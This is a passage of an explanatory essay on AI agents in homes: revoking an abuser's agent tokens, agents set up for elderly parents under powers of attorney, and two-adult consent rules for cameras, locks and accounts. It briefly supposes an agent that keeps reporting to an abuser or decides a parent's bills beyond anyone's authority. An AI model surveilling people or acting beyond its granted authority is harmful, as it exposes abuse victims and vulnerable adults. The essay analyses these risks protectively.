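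The law doesn't mention AI agents, but it defines access as the ability to get data from a device or send it commands, which probably covers an abuser's agent. A company that closes the abuser's account should therefore also cancel any tokens the abuser gave to an agent, because the agent might otherwise keep reporting to the abuser.

### Setting up an agent for an elderly parent

An adult child who connects an agent to a parent's bank and email accounts gains much of the authority granted by a power of attorney, a document in which one person authorizes another to act for them, often over money. The parent must understand a power of attorney when signing it, but setting up an agent requires only the parent's password. The product cannot tell whether the parent agreed or was capable of agreeing.

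Under the model act that most American states have adopted, the holder of the power must also act in good faith, stay within the powers granted and follow the parent's known wishes. Unless the document provides otherwise, the holder must avoid conflicts of interest and keep records of money spent. Some actions require express permission, including making gifts, changing who inherits an account and passing the authority to someone else. A daughter who lets an AI agent decide which of her father's bills to pay may therefore be exceeding her own authority, though courts don't seem to have settled whether using software counts as passing it on.

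The company behind an AI agent may have a duty to the parent if it operates the agent under its own identity, though the agent itself has none. Consumer Reports argues that such a company could be the user's legal agent, required to act reasonably and competently. Responsibility is much less clear when the AI agent signs in with the parent's own login.

A parent can revoke a power of attorney while they still have the mental capacity to do so. As with an access token, revocation can take time to work, because a bank that hasn't heard about it may keep accepting the holder's instructions. A durable power is meant to continue after the parent loses capacity, but from then on the parent can't revoke it. Under the model act, relatives and others can ask a court to review what the holder has done, but nobody outside the family is likely to know that an AI agent exists.

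These legal duties work mainly when someone other than the person holding the power can see the accounts. Children and caregivers have still used powers of attorney to empty bank accounts, and nobody knows how often, because many victims don't notice or don't want to report their own child. Abuse happens even in England and Wales, which require registration before anyone uses a lasting power of attorney and have a public office that investigates complaints.

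An agent could make that easier. While still well, the parent could agree to let it read bills and warn about unusual ones, and to have copies of the bank statements sent to a second relative. The son or daughter should keep a written note of what the parent agreed to, and leave instructions by the parent's phone for pausing the agent. If a power of attorney exists, the agent should get no more authority than the document gives its holder.

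### What should need both adults

Requiring both adults' consent protects each of them from an agent that watches them or locks them out, but it also gives each a veto. Suppose a router update needs both to approve, and each independently fails to answer within a day 20% of the time. Approval will take more than a day 36% of the time (1 − 0.8²), even if neither objects. A partner who objects could block a repair for months, or keep a camera running if switching it off also requires both to approve.

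People who write powers of attorney in England and Wales face the same choice. They can require two holders to act together, let either act alone, or require agreement only for certain decisions. Requiring both to act together guards against one of them being dishonest, but the arrangement normally ends if either dies or steps down, unless the document names a replacement.

A mixed rule suits a household best. Before the agent gets access that would let it watch an adult or shut them out, that adult should have to consent, and they should be able to end the access without anyone else's agreement. Routine repairs should need only one adult's approval.

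| Power | Who can grant it to the agent | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading one adult's mail, messages or location | That adult | That adult |
| Using indoor cameras or microphones | Both adults | Either adult |
| Spending from a joint account | Both adults, with a cap | Either adult |
| Installing the maker's updates, or closing the water valve | Either adult | Either adult, with notice to the other |
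| Changing the heating within set limits | Either adult | Either adult |
| Removing an adult from the lock or router, or deleting the shared log | Nobody | Not applicable |

Few products can enforce the rules in this table. Two adults can enforce some of them by each using a separate agent on a separate account and registering under their own name on the lock and cameras.

Ranking the users wouldn't settle a dispute between them. In one test, Yang, Zhu and colleagues had models favor the higher-ranking person when instructions conflicted, but they warn that ranking people by seniority can reinforce power imbalances. At home, the top rank would probably go to whoever created the account.

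Removing a person is harder than removing an agent. If either adult can delete the other from the door lock, an abuser can shut a partner out, but if both must agree, the partner can't remove the abuser. Software can't tell which of them is dangerous, so a court or a process like California's should decide whom to remove. In the meantime, everyone in the house has some control that no account holder can take away if the lock always opens by hand from the inside, the thermostat has a dial and the camera has a shutter.

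Withdrawing access can provoke a controlling partner, so California forbids companies to notify the person whose access they cut off. *Harness-MU* similarly bars refusals from revealing who has access. If someone asks an agent for their partner's location, the agent could likewise answer that it isn't available without saying that the partner turned it off, though a suspicious person may guess anyway.
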